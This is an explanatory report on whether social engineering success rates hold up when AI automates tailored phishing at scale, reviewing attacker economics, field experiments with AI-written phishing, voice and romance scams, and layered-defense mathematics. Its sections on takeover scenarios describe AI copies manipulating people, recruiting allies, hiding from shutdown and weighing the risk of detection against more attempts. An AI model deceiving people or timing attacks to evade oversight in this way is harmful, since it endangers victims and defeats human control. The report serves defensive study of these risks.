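# Whether social engineering success rates hold up at machine scale

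## What is claimed about social engineering at machine scale?

Social engineering means deceiving a person into giving access, information or money. It can bypass technical defenses, because an attacker who persuades an employee to type her password into a fake login page does not need to break the encryption that protects the real one. The pretext is the false story and identity that the attacker presents to the target. Social engineering by email is called phishing. Generic phishing sends the same message to many people, while spear phishing uses a message written for one recipient from facts about that person.

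In generic phishing, an attacker sends the same email to a hospital payroll clerk and 100,000 other people, saying that their mailboxes are full and that they must log in to keep them. In spear phishing, the message is tailored to its target. An attacker might read online that the clerk spoke at a payroll conference in May, then email her a link to the speakers' photographs while posing as the organizer. This false identity and the offer of photographs are the pretext. If she follows the link, the attacker has a click. He has a compromise, meaning working access to an account or system, only if she then enters a password that works.

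Researching and writing a message tailored to one person, such as a note to a clerk about her conference, takes a human time, so few people used to receive such messages. AI can now do both the research and the writing. Some scenarios in which AI systems take power from humans assume that an AI could get past human defenses by deceiving people, and that with enough copies running it could try millions of tailored pretexts at once. Skeptics answer that sending so many messages exposes the attacker, as it did with email spam.

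### The scaling argument

The case for worry has four premises:

1. Deception tailored to its target works often, and much more often than a generic message.
2. AI makes the tailoring nearly free.
3. AI can make millions of attempts at the same time.
4. One success may be enough.

If all four hold, an attack can be worthwhile even if nearly every attempt fails, because a program that makes ten million approaches can work with a success rate too low for a human con artist to live on.

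The premises come from two literatures, one on AI takeover and the other on crime with AI tools. In the takeover literature, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation among the "cognitive superpowers" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, an AI could use the skill to escape human control and win support. Bostrom would call the skill a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. This argument relies on the quality of the persuasion. An AI that persuasive would presumably succeed within a few tries, so the number of tries would hardly matter.

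In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems only about as capable as people could still defeat humanity through their numbers. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, threats or genuine promises, and those allies could rent servers and property where the AIs would be safe from shutdown. *What could an AI-caused existential catastrophe actually look like?*, an article from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists similar methods, including payment and promises of future wealth.

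Karnofsky's AIs behave well for most of his scenario. He expects them to avoid isolated, doomed attacks and wait for an opening, because humans who saw what was coming could still attack or shut down the places that house most of the servers. Bostrom's scenario also has a stage of covert preparation, so both writers already treat early discovery as a danger to the AIs' plans. Neither scenario is built on a mass mailing, and Karnofsky gives no success rate for manipulation.

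The claim that AI makes tailoring cheaper comes from researchers who study misuse by people. Brundage, Avin and colleagues stated it early and clearly in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They call an AI system efficient if, once trained, it does a task more quickly or cheaply than a human could, and scalable if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. They argue that a system with both properties eases the "tradeoff between the scale and efficacy of attacks". Their main example was mass spear phishing, which was infeasible when they wrote. They expected that attackers might no longer need to speak the target's language and would become less selective about their targets.

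Six years later, Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024) reported in *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* that large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could automate every phase of phishing, from collecting targets to checking and improving the emails, and cut the cost by more than 95%. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, put the cost at about three cents per tailored email. They also explicitly state the last premise, that a single compromise is often enough to infiltrate an organization's IT infrastructure.

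That premise is the loosest of the four because it doesn't specify what a success is enough to achieve. Most organizations have several layers of defense, and the payroll clerk's password gets an attacker through one of them. Czybik and colleagues themselves recommend dividing networks into segments and giving each account as few rights as possible, so that one deceived employee does not lead to a breach.

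The argument also needs a fifth premise, usually unstated, that the attempts are independent. This means that the outcome of one attempt does not change the others' chances of success. Attempts are linked if a defender can tell that they come from one source, so that catching one helps to stop the rest. If ten million approaches are linked, one suspicious clerk who reports hers may cause many of the others to fail.

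### The counterargument

Skeptics dispute the unstated premise that success rates hold up at scale. They point to aggregate countermeasures, which are defenses that compare many attempts and act on all the related ones. A blocklist is the simplest example. Once somebody reports a web address as fraudulent, mail systems and browsers everywhere can block it, and the more messages contain that address, the sooner somebody will report it.

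The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case for relying on defenses of this sort. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they point out that phishing emails are just regular emails. The malicious content is in the web page or the attachment, which the model writing the text has no access to. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, including marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that tailoring has become easy, and in their own small tests, language models used public information to write persuasive phishing emails for particular individuals. They conclude that defenses belong downstream of the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, they name email scanners and blocklists of web addresses, which defenders have been improving for a couple of decades.

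Their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), adds browser protections against malicious sites, operating-system features that prevent unauthorized access, and training for users. On takeover, Narayanan and Kapoor think that the defenses society needs against misuse will also protect it against an AI that acts against its developers' intent, and they expect AI to help defenders too. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) similarly says that the most effective interventions against spear phishing may be those that limit the harm, but it leaves open whether better models will help attackers or defenders more.

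Another claim, from an older source, is that volume itself helps the defender. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014) that attacks which reach millions are "highly visible". Because they are broadcast widely, they alert defenders, who increase their efforts, and other criminals, who join in and compete for the same victims.

Herley had in mind messages that were much the same for everyone. If an attacker sends ten million different pretexts, a filter has little common text to match, but the messages may still share domains, servers, sender identities and fake login pages. Czybik and colleagues found their emails hard to tell from legitimate ones by the writing, but noted that the sender names, which they had reused, would have been a reliable signal for filtering. They had also assumed that an attacker would reuse domains across victims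 in order to register fewer of them. How well aggregate countermeasures work against tailored messages therefore depends a good deal on how much a large-scale attacker has to reuse.

### Why reach and quality used to exclude each other

Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) uses attackers' costs to explain why only a small fraction of the then nearly two billion internet users seemed to come to harm each year, even though many neglected basic precautions. A scalable attack, such as generic phishing, costs almost the same however many people it reaches. A non-scalable attack takes effort for each target, so its cost rises in proportion to the number of targets. Herley still classified spear phishing as non-scalable in 2014.

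Targeted attacks reach far fewer people than spam. Herley takes a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800, and assumes that the sender just broke even. An attacker who spends one hour of minimum-wage work on each target reaches only 386 people for the same money. Herley cites an experiment by Jagatic and colleagues in which generic phishing succeeded with 16% of recipients and targeted phishing with 72%. That 4.5-fold improvement cannot make up for a reach that may be 100,000 times smaller. The targeted attacker therefore has to look for people worth far more than the average. Fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, and the rest are protected because they aren't worth the effort of an individual attack.

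The table compares the newer cost figure with Herley's to show how much further the same $2,800 reaches with automation. It counts only the cost of producing and sending the messages.

| Method | Cost per target | Targets reached for $2,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic spam (Herley's campaign) | $0.000008 | 350,000,000 |
| Tailored by a language model (Czybik and colleagues) | $0.03 | about 93,000 |
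| Tailored by hand, seven minutes at $10 an hour | $1.17 | 2,400 |
| Tailored by hand, one hour at minimum wage (Herley) | $7.25 | 386 |

Automated tailoring reaches about 240 times as many people as an hour of manual work does, but it still costs nearly 4,000 times as much per target as the spam did. Heiding and colleagues wrote that full automation brings personalized attacks down to the cost of mass mailings, which is too strong on these figures. Most of the three cents per target pays for computing, so the cost should fall as computing gets cheaper. Three cents is "nearly free" compared with human labor, but it is thousands of times what an attacker makes if each message earns a thousandth of a cent.

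### When an attack pays

Whether three cents is cheap depends on what a success brings in and how rare successes are. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, put this into a formula. In a population of N people, a share d are viable targets, meaning that an attack on them yields a net gain G. An attack on anyone else yields nothing and costs the attacker C. He cannot see who is viable, but he can guess from what he knows about people, and he attacks a share t of the viable targets (the true positive rate) and a share f of the others (the false positive rate). His expected return is

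N × [d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C]

so the campaign pays when d·t·G exceeds (1 − d)·f·C, that is, when the gains from the hits outweigh the cost of the wasted attempts. An attacker who tries everybody has t = f = 1, and the condition becomes d > C/(G + C). If 1% of people are viable, a success has to bring in more than 99 times the cost of an attempt.

An attacker who cannot meet that condition has to select targets, which is hard when victims are rare. Herley considers a scoring method that ranks a random viable target above a random non-viable one nine times out of ten. If attacking everyone in even the top-scoring 1% of the population is not worthwhile, the most profitable strategy reaches only about 5% of the viable targets. The attacker also needs many victims to learn what victims look like, but he cannot find many until he has learned this.

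The formula also explains why Nigerian scammers say they are from Nigeria, the question in Herley's title. Sending the email takes little effort, but the long correspondence afterwards takes a lot. A ridiculous story drives away everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer spends his time on the people most likely to pay.

In this illustration, the gain and the share of viable targets are invented. Suppose 1 target in 10,000 is viable, a success yields $2,000, and the attacker tries everyone. He breaks even when an attempt costs $2,000 ÷ 9,999, or about $0.20. Czybik and colleagues allowed seven minutes of human work for each handwritten email, which costs $1.17 at $10 an hour, so an attacker who writes by hand loses about 97 cents per target. The three-cent email earns about 17 cents per target. Over a million targets, either method produces 100 successes and brings in $200,000, but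 the handwritten emails cost nearly $1.17 million and the three-cent emails cost $30,000.

To break even, this attacker needs about 1 viable person in 1,700 when working by hand, but only about 1 in 67,000 with automation. An automated attempt costs three cents and replaces seven minutes of work, so the attacker can profitably target a wider pool of people, as Brundage and colleagues had predicted.

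Countermeasures change the terms of the same formula, and a moderately good filter is enough to erase the example's thin margin. If a filter stops nine messages in ten, the share of targets who are effectively viable drops from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The break-even cost drops to two cents, and the three-cent email loses money. If a blocklist makes a $10 domain useless after 1,000 messages, that adds a cent to the cost of each. Herley also insists that C include the cost of finding victims and turning access into money, and the three cents covers neither.

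### An attacker who wants access

Everything so far assumes the attacker is after money. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley stresses how hard it is to turn access into cash. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, and stolen credentials reportedly sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar. But an attacker who wants the customer records or control of the server is often done once he is in.

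An AI attempting a takeover is closer to this second kind of attacker, but its G is different. It can skip the cashing-out, and a foothold in the right system might be worth vastly more to it than $2,000. Herley notes that an attacker who places infinite value on each viable target will attack everyone. The economics of crime understate the danger on this point.

Other changes have the opposite effect. Viable targets become scarcer, since compromising a data center administrator may help the attacker while compromising most payroll clerks does not. Repeated successes also add less, because the tenth compromise of a network is worth little after the first. The largest change is in C, because a spammer whose email gets reported loses a fraction of a cent and perhaps a domain, while an AI that depends on nobody noticing, as Karnofsky's do, could lose the whole plan. Herley's C is also a fixed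 sum per wasted attempt, whereas the risk of exposure grows with the number of attempts a defender can link. Such an attacker may reach a point where another attempt does it more harm than good, even if the attempt is free.

### What a success rate counts

Both camps quote success rates, but the rates often measure different things. A success rate is the share of attempts that achieve a stated result, which may be a click, compliance (the person does what the message asks), a compromise or a payment. Far more people click than end up paying, so "10%" means little unless the result is stated. Under Herley's standard, which is the strictest, an attacker who steals a banking password but cannot irreversibly move the money has failed.

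The choice of denominator matters just as much. In one part of their experiment, Czybik and colleagues sent the same generic message, written by a language model, to 2,165 university addresses. The mail system delivered 1,735 of the messages and 65 recipients clicked, a rate of 3.0% per message sent and 3.7% per message delivered. The first rate matters to an attacker who pays for every message, and the second to someone who wants to know how gullible people are. Neither rate captures the effect of filtering, because the sending server was on the spam filter's list of approved senders throughout the study. Many phishing experiments test people, so their success rates leave out the defenses on which Narayanan and Kapoor rely.

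The rate per person is the share of people who fall for at least one message over some period. Someone who receives a dozen tailored emails in a year has a dozen chances to be fooled. The rate per campaign is the chance that at least one attempt somewhere succeeds. By that measure, the university mailing was a complete success with a click rate of 3%. When proponents of the scaling argument say that one success may be enough, they mean the campaign rate, but experiments mostly report rates per message. Converting a message rate into a campaign rate requires an assumption about how independent the attempts are.

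## How often do people fall for messages tailored by AI?

In the largest independent field test of AI spear phishing, about one recipient in ten clicked on the link. Other experiments have produced rates from under 3% to 54%. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in who the targets were, what they had agreed to and what counted as a success.

### The university experiment

Czybik and colleagues ran the field test at TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular phishing training. The 7,741 participants were researchers, administrators, technical staff and working students. Given only a person's email address, a program searched the web. Language models turned the results into a short profile, chose a sender from a list of invented senders and wrote an email containing a link. Most of the emails dealt with university matters, such as a conference invitation or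 an offer to collaborate.

The search found public information about 4,010 people, so only they could be sent spear phishing emails. The AI system wrote to 3,310 of them, and a senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote to another 100. Everybody else received one of two generic messages. One was a password notice for the university's file-sharing service, written by a person, and the other was a staff survey invitation written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

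| Type of email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Rate per message sent | Rate per message delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing, AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Spear phishing, human | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Generic, AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Generic, human | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report a rate of 10.0% for AI spear phishing, but they calculate it per message sent, while their other three headline rates are per message delivered. Per message delivered, the rate is 10.4%. The difference is small because nearly all of the tailored emails arrived, whereas a fifth of the AI's generic emails were not delivered.

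The handwritten spear phishing emails succeeded more than twice as often as the AI's. Only 99 of the handwritten emails arrived, so the true rate for emails of that quality could plausibly be between 17% and 34%. Even 17% is well above the AI's rate.

### Does tailoring triple the click rate?

Czybik and colleagues write in their abstract that AI spear phishing "almost triples" the click rate of generic phishing, and elsewhere they put the factor at 2.74. That number matches the ratio between the click rates of all spear phishing (354 clicks from 3,276 delivered emails, including handwritten ones) and all generic phishing (144 clicks from 3,653). The click rate for AI spear phishing alone was 2.6 times the generic rate.

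A bigger problem is that the two kinds of email mostly went to different kinds of people. Everyone who received spear phishing had some presence on the public web, while most of those who received generic phishing had none. People with a web presence may click more on any email, perhaps because they use their accounts every day or are used to hearing from strangers. To account for this, Czybik and colleagues randomly picked 600 people with public information and sent them generic messages instead. The table shows clicks per message delivered. It leaves out the 100 people who received handwritten spear phishing and splits the other 3,910 with public information into three groups by profile length.

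| Public information | Spear phishing, AI | Generic, AI | Generic, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 7.6% (7 of 92) | 3.3% (3 of 91) |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 7.2% (6 of 83) | 6.1% (6 of 98) |
| Much | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.6% (5 of 89) | 5.3% (5 of 94) |
| All three groups | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) | 6.8% (18 of 264) | 4.9% (14 of 283) |
| None | not sent | 3.2% (47 of 1,471) | 4.0% (65 of 1,635) |

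People with public information clicked more on generic messages than people without it, especially on the AI's survey invitation. The 600 controls clicked on 32 of the 547 generic emails that reached them, or 5.9%. Tailoring therefore raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8, or 1.5 when compared with the AI's generic message alone. Because the control groups were small, the combined figures are consistent with any factor between 1.2 and 2.5. Tailoring very probably helped, but "almost doubles" would be a fairer summary of its effect.

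The factor also depends on which generic message is used for comparison, and this experiment included only two. In 2024 the same university tested its academic staff with a fake Outlook password notice, which 5.3% of recipients clicked, and its other staff with a fake Webex notice, which 7.0% clicked. The click rate for the AI's tailored emails was only about 50% higher than for the Webex notice. Czybik and colleagues suggest that staff may have become better at spotting such templates since then, though they also mention vacations and inactive accounts.

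The first premise of the scaling argument was that tailored messages deceive people much more often than generic ones. Herley's calculation allowed for a 4.5-fold gain from tailoring, and the gain here was less than half of that. But the gain doesn't need to be large when an email costs three cents. Each extra click from tailoring cost roughly 70 cents, which is cheap for an attacker who wants to get into one organization and has only a few thousand employees to try.

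### More information, fewer clicks

The people with the most public information about them clicked least on the tailored emails, at about half the rate of the other two groups. They clicked on the generic messages nearly as often, so tailoring had hardly any effect on them.

Czybik and colleagues think the click rate halved in the group with the most detailed profiles because of how the model wrote the emails. They think it repeated the few facts in a short profile, which kept the email specific to the recipient, but paraphrased more when the profile was long, dropping details and drifting off the subject. Their measurements support this only weakly. The typical email to someone in the most detailed group reused 17% of the words in the profile, compared with 18% in the other two groups, which is a small difference to explain a halved click rate. They also suggest that prominent people may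 be more alert to phishing or treat their email differently, but the control groups are too small to confirm or rule this out.

How much better models will help attackers depends on which of the two explanations is right. The models that wrote the profiles and emails had 14 billion parameters each, few enough to run on one graphics card, and a stronger model should be better at picking the one detail that will persuade someone. If poor writing was the problem, stronger models will fix it. But if the people themselves are the reason, better models will help less, and the targets who are easiest to research will also be among the hardest to fool.

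### What the click rate leaves out

Several features of the experiment pushed the click rate down. The university told everyone beforehand that a phishing exercise was coming and asked them to delete suspicious emails. Czybik and colleagues cite another field experiment in which people who had received no warning clicked more. The university also trains its staff regularly. The researchers used only models they could run on their own hardware, partly for privacy and partly because a real attacker might want to avoid the records a commercial service keeps. In a small side trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles than their models did.

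For these reasons they treat their 10% as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and the 24.2% for handwritten emails as an upper bound on what better models might reach. The lower bound seems reasonable for people who actually see the email. The upper bound is harder to defend, because it comes from one researcher who spent seven minutes on each target, and a stronger model might do better.

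Other features pushed the apparent success rate up. The spam filter was set to let every email through. The links led only to a page about phishing, so nobody knows how many people who clicked would have entered a password. According to *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026), a click alone often does not compromise a target's system, because security software checks links and prevents automatic downloads.

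Czybik and colleagues also tested what the filter would have done without those instructions. The university's commercial spam filter and threat-management system flagged 1 of 3,949 emails. This is a problem for anyone who relies on scanners to recognize phishing by its wording. The reused sender names would have been a better clue. The model had only 12 to choose from, so each name appeared on more than 270 emails on average. A defender who noticed one of these names could have blocked the rest of that sender's emails with a single rule. The experiment did not measure how many people would have clicked before somebody noticed.

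### Where the 54% figure comes from

A much higher rate, 54%, often turns up in news coverage. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, measured it on a group of about 25 people. They recruited 101 participants in all, through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and offered each a $5 gift card or a donation. The participants gave their affiliation and field of work and expected to receive "targeted marketing emails". The researchers divided them at random into four groups:

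- A control group received a reworked spam email, and 12% clicked.
- A second group received an email by human experts, and 54% clicked.
- A third group received emails that an AI tool had researched and written without help, and 54% clicked.
- A fourth group received emails from the same tool after a person had checked and sometimes corrected them, and 56% clicked.

With groups this small, the true rate for the AI's emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 70%. The recruitment probably raised the rate, because participants had signed up to receive emails that matched their interests. But only 60 of the 101 claimed the gift card or clicked after signing up, so some of the rest may never have seen the message, which would have lowered the rate.

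Many retellings have garbled the comparison. Microsoft's 2025 Digital Defense Report gave 54% for "AI-automated phishing emails" and 12% for "standard attempts", and PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* then described the standard attempts as human ones. The 12% was for a spam message that the researchers had taken from their own inboxes and toned down until email programs stopped blocking it. The human experts scored 54%, the same as the AI.

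Even that tie is less informative than it seems, because the experts sent everyone in their group the same email, an offer of research assistant positions in interdisciplinary projects. The AI researched each of its targets, and its profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases, yet its emails did no better than that one well-chosen offer. Heiding and colleagues doubt that the experts' approach would work on a larger and more varied audience, which seems right. But an attacker whose targets all want the same thing may gain little from tailoring emails to each of them.

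The same researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as a filter. It recognized 97.25% of 363 phishing emails, most of them AI-written, and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. It detected a far higher share than the commercial filter in Braunschweig, although the two systems handled different emails. Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low, which matters because a filter that blocked even a few percent of ordinary mail would be a serious nuisance.

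*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) appeared in a journal in June 2026. It reports the same four click rates from the 2024 experiment and does not test newer models.

### A vendor's comparison

Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) has the largest count of AI-tailored emails. Hoxhunt's AI agent wrote simulated phishing emails for the company's customers, using facts such as a person's role and country. Hoxhunt compared them with emails from its red team, people whose job is to attack an organization to test it. Hoxhunt has an interest in the result because it sells phishing training to companies and the agent is one of its products.

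| Date | Clicks on AI emails | Clicks on human emails |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% |

Hoxhunt describes this as a 55% improvement in AI relative to humans. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt's research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) points out that the AI's rate was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2023, while the red team's rate fell by almost half. Hoxhunt warns against comparing the absolute rates across years, because it tested single prompts to a chatbot in 2023 and an agent only later. Without that comparison, however, Hoxhunt can't show a trend, only that the AI led by half a percentage point in the latest round.

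These rates are all low, which may be more useful to know than how they rank. Hoxhunt's agent sent 70,000 emails in each of the last two rounds, and fewer than 3% of the recipients clicked. The recipients worked for companies that pay for phishing training, and the emails used fewer personal facts than those in Braunschweig. By Hoxhunt's count, AI wrote less than 5% of the phishing emails that got past filters in 2024, so the recipients had probably seen few like these before.

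### A week of conversation

A scammer in a chat can adapt to each reply, unlike one who sends a single email. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, a scam in which the criminal befriends or courts a victim by text message for weeks and then steers them toward a fake cryptocurrency investment. They recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, and told them the research was about online relationships. Of the 32 who enrolled in the main study, 22 completed it. Each participant chatted over WhatsApp with two partners, a person and an AI system posing as a person, for at least 15 minutes each per day for seven days.

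On the last day, both partners asked each participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (four people). Participants also reported more trust in the AI partner and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Some suspected at times that it was an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its denials.

The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and professional scammers might have done better. The requests also differed. The humans recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, each with its own pretext. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than investing savings. The participants had agreed to keep talking for a week, whereas a real target can ignore the first message. The 46% therefore measures compliance among people who had already passed the stage at which scammers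 lose most of their targets.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 insiders from the compounds in Southeast Asia where criminal syndicates run these scams. Most were trafficking survivors forced to work there. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff handled first contact and trust-building, which consist mostly of scripted text that a language model could produce. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onward described using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft replies. None described an AI that ran a whole scam. Insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than access to the models, and that senior staff took over to extract the money.

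Tailoring a long conversation was therefore not yet "nearly free" in the sense the scaling argument needs, at least compared with forced labor. Better models also do not remove a second cost, the bought identities that scammers often use to set up their social media profiles. Each identity costs $70 to $100, thousands of times the price of a tailored email. Scammers can spread that cost by using one profile on many victims, but a single report could then expose all of those conversations.

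Romance-baiting scams are hard to detect from the content of the messages. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations through three filters that AI and internet companies provide for catching harmful text. None detected a scam, and the few conversations they flagged were false alarms, such as a friendly joke that one filter classed as harassment. One of the filters caught 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which use threats and urgency, whereas romance-baiting looks like friendship until somebody mentions money.

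### Voice calls

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues tested voice phishing, or "vishing", by having an AI system make live calls to 240 paid volunteers. The volunteers played employees of an invented company, and the AI tried to talk them into revealing confidential information. It succeeded with 52% of them. The rate was 77% among those who had heard nothing about the risk and 33% among those given the strongest warning.

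The volunteers had no real secrets to protect and no employer to answer to, and they knew that a call was part of their paid job. Figueiredo and colleagues say the results do not carry over directly to real victims. The effect of the warnings is more believable than the absolute rates, because all four groups shared the same artificial setting. A strong warning cut disclosure by more than half, but a third of the warned participants still gave the information away. Each success cost the caller between $0.50 and $1.16.

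In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample but a weaker measure. They gave 4,100 US adults a recording or transcript of a scam call and asked whether they would comply, though people may misjudge how they would react to a real call. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% said that they would or might. The share was highest, at 36%, for a call in which a relative seemed to be in distress. The best synthetic voices scored about as well as human ones. Heiding and colleagues conclude that the present danger comes from cheap automation rather than superhuman persuasion, though they don't rule out the latter in future systems.

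### Newer studies, older models

No public field trial appears to have measured click rates with a frontier model from 2026. The newer studies of tailored messages mostly ask people what they would do. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed AI phishing emails with different amounts of personal detail to 180 working adults in the United States, who knew the emails were simulated phishing. With each additional level of personalization, the odds that a participant said they would click rose by 28%, so a 10% chance would become about 12.5%. This agrees with Braunschweig in direction and suggests a moderate effect. Participants who did not intend to click were also less likely to say they would report a more personalized message. If people behave that way at work, defenders would get fewer leads.

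In September 2026 the Utah news outlet KSL reported in *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* that AI-written messages fooled people 28% of the time and human-written ones 21%. The figures come from a Brigham Young University pilot study of text messages, which *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) had already described. The AI messages were written by GPT-4, a model from 2023. Participants rated messages written for them, and a message counted as a success if it scored above the level at which they said they would click. The email company Paubox noted that the confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.9 percentage points in favor of the human writers to 16.3 points in favor of the model. The study therefore does not establish that either was better.

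The models in the Braunschweig experiment were small even for their time, and several generations of models have followed those in the 2024 email trial. Stronger models may well get more clicks than the measured rates suggest, and the handwritten emails show that there was room for improvement. Nobody has published how much current models have improved on those rates, which is the evidence that would matter most.

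### From thousands of people to millions

Only a few kinds of rate rest on thousands of people. For email tailored by AI, there are the 3,177 messages delivered in Braunschweig and Hoxhunt's two rounds of 70,000. Czybik and colleagues list three more large trials in which AI wrote the emails but did not tailor them to individuals:

- Weinz and colleagues tested 36,699 people in organizations of different sizes and saw click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies.
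- Sniegowski tested 23,743 people with models adapted for the purpose.
- Bethany and colleagues tested 9,129 people at a university with emails that seemed to come from inside it. The AI's messages worked as well as those of communications professionals.

All of these trials used email, and the rates quoted from them are click rates. The only study of telephone calls with a sample in the thousands asked people what they would do. The rate for giving away information on a live call comes from 240 volunteers, and the rate for obeying a request after a week of conversation comes from 22. None of these experiments measured how often an AI-tailored message led to a real compromise or payment.

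No experiment has measured any of these rates for AI-tailored messages over millions of people. Hoxhunt drew its recipients from a user base of 2.5 million. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks, but it concerns how organizations should test their staff, and recommends that they count leaked passwords and reports as well as clicks.

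If the Braunschweig click rate held at scale, a million delivered emails would produce about 104,000 clicks. The experiment cannot show whether it would hold, because each participant received a single message from a server that the filter always let through. That setup prevented the most obvious cause of a lower rate, which is one recipient's report blocking the emails to others.

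## How does the chance of a break-in grow with the number of attempts?

If one person's report never blocks the messages to others, an attacker with enough attempts can manage with a very low success rate. Let s be the chance that one attempt leads to a compromise, and N the number of attempts. Each attempt fails with chance 1 − s. If the attempts are independent, all of them fail with chance (1 − s)^N, so the chance L that at least one succeeds is

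L = 1 − (1 − s)^N

If s is 0.001, someone who made one attempt a day would wait almost three years, on average, for a success. The table shows what happens when the same person can make many attempts.

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one compromise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

A thousand attempts produce one success on average, but the chance of at least one success is 63% rather than 100% because some runs of a thousand contain more than one success and others contain none.

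### Why the formula favors volume

When s is small, the chance of a break-in depends almost entirely on s multiplied by N, so an attacker who is ten times less persuasive can make up for it with ten times as many attempts. Ten million approaches that each have a one-in-a-million chance of success give almost the same chance of a break-in as 10,000 approaches at one in a thousand. The scaling argument depends on this tradeoff, which allows an AI of ordinary persuasiveness to reach near certainty, provided that attempts take little effort or money and one success is enough.

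Herley thought that an attacker who keeps trying until something works was a realistic threat to some targets, but that most people would never face one because there were too few criminals. The internet had two billion users, so even two million criminals would be outnumbered a thousand to one. Several hundred million copies of an AI, as in Karnofsky's scenario, would end that shortage of attackers.

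Each extra attempt adds less to the chance of at least one success. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 attempts raises it by 23 percentage points, but going from 3,000 to 4,000 raises it by only 3. A thief profits from every success, however, so what matters to him is the expected number of successes, s × N, which keeps growing. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates yearly damage from cybercrime by combining the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance of success and the harm per success. The experts consulted for the paper disagreed far more about the quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about the probabilities. In any model of this kind, damage rises in proportion to the number of attempts unless the modeler makes the chance of success fall as attempts increase.

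### What layers do to the odds

Getting at something valuable usually takes more than one deception. Suppose an attacker wants to redirect a hospital's salary payments. He has to get past six layers: the mail filter, the payroll clerk (who has to believe his email and enter her password), the second login factor, the check for unfamiliar devices, the limits on what her account can change, and the colleague who approves changes to bank details.

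Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studies such chains mathematically. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, assumes that each of n layers fails with chance p, independently of the others. An attempt then gets through all of them with chance p^n, which takes the place of s in the first formula:

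L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

If each layer fails one time in ten and the attacker makes 10,000 attempts, the results are as follows.

| Layers | Chance that one attempt passes them all | Chance of at least one break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% |

When both L and p^n are small, the formula simplifies to N ≈ L/p^n, where N is the number of attempts an attacker needs for a chance L of getting in. Each new layer multiplies N by 1/p, which is ten in this example. For a 1% chance, the attacker needs 100 attempts against four layers, 10,000 against six and ten million against nine. Three more layers therefore offset a thousandfold increase in attempts. Lohn concludes that small increases in the number or quality of defenses can make up for exponential increases in independent attacks.

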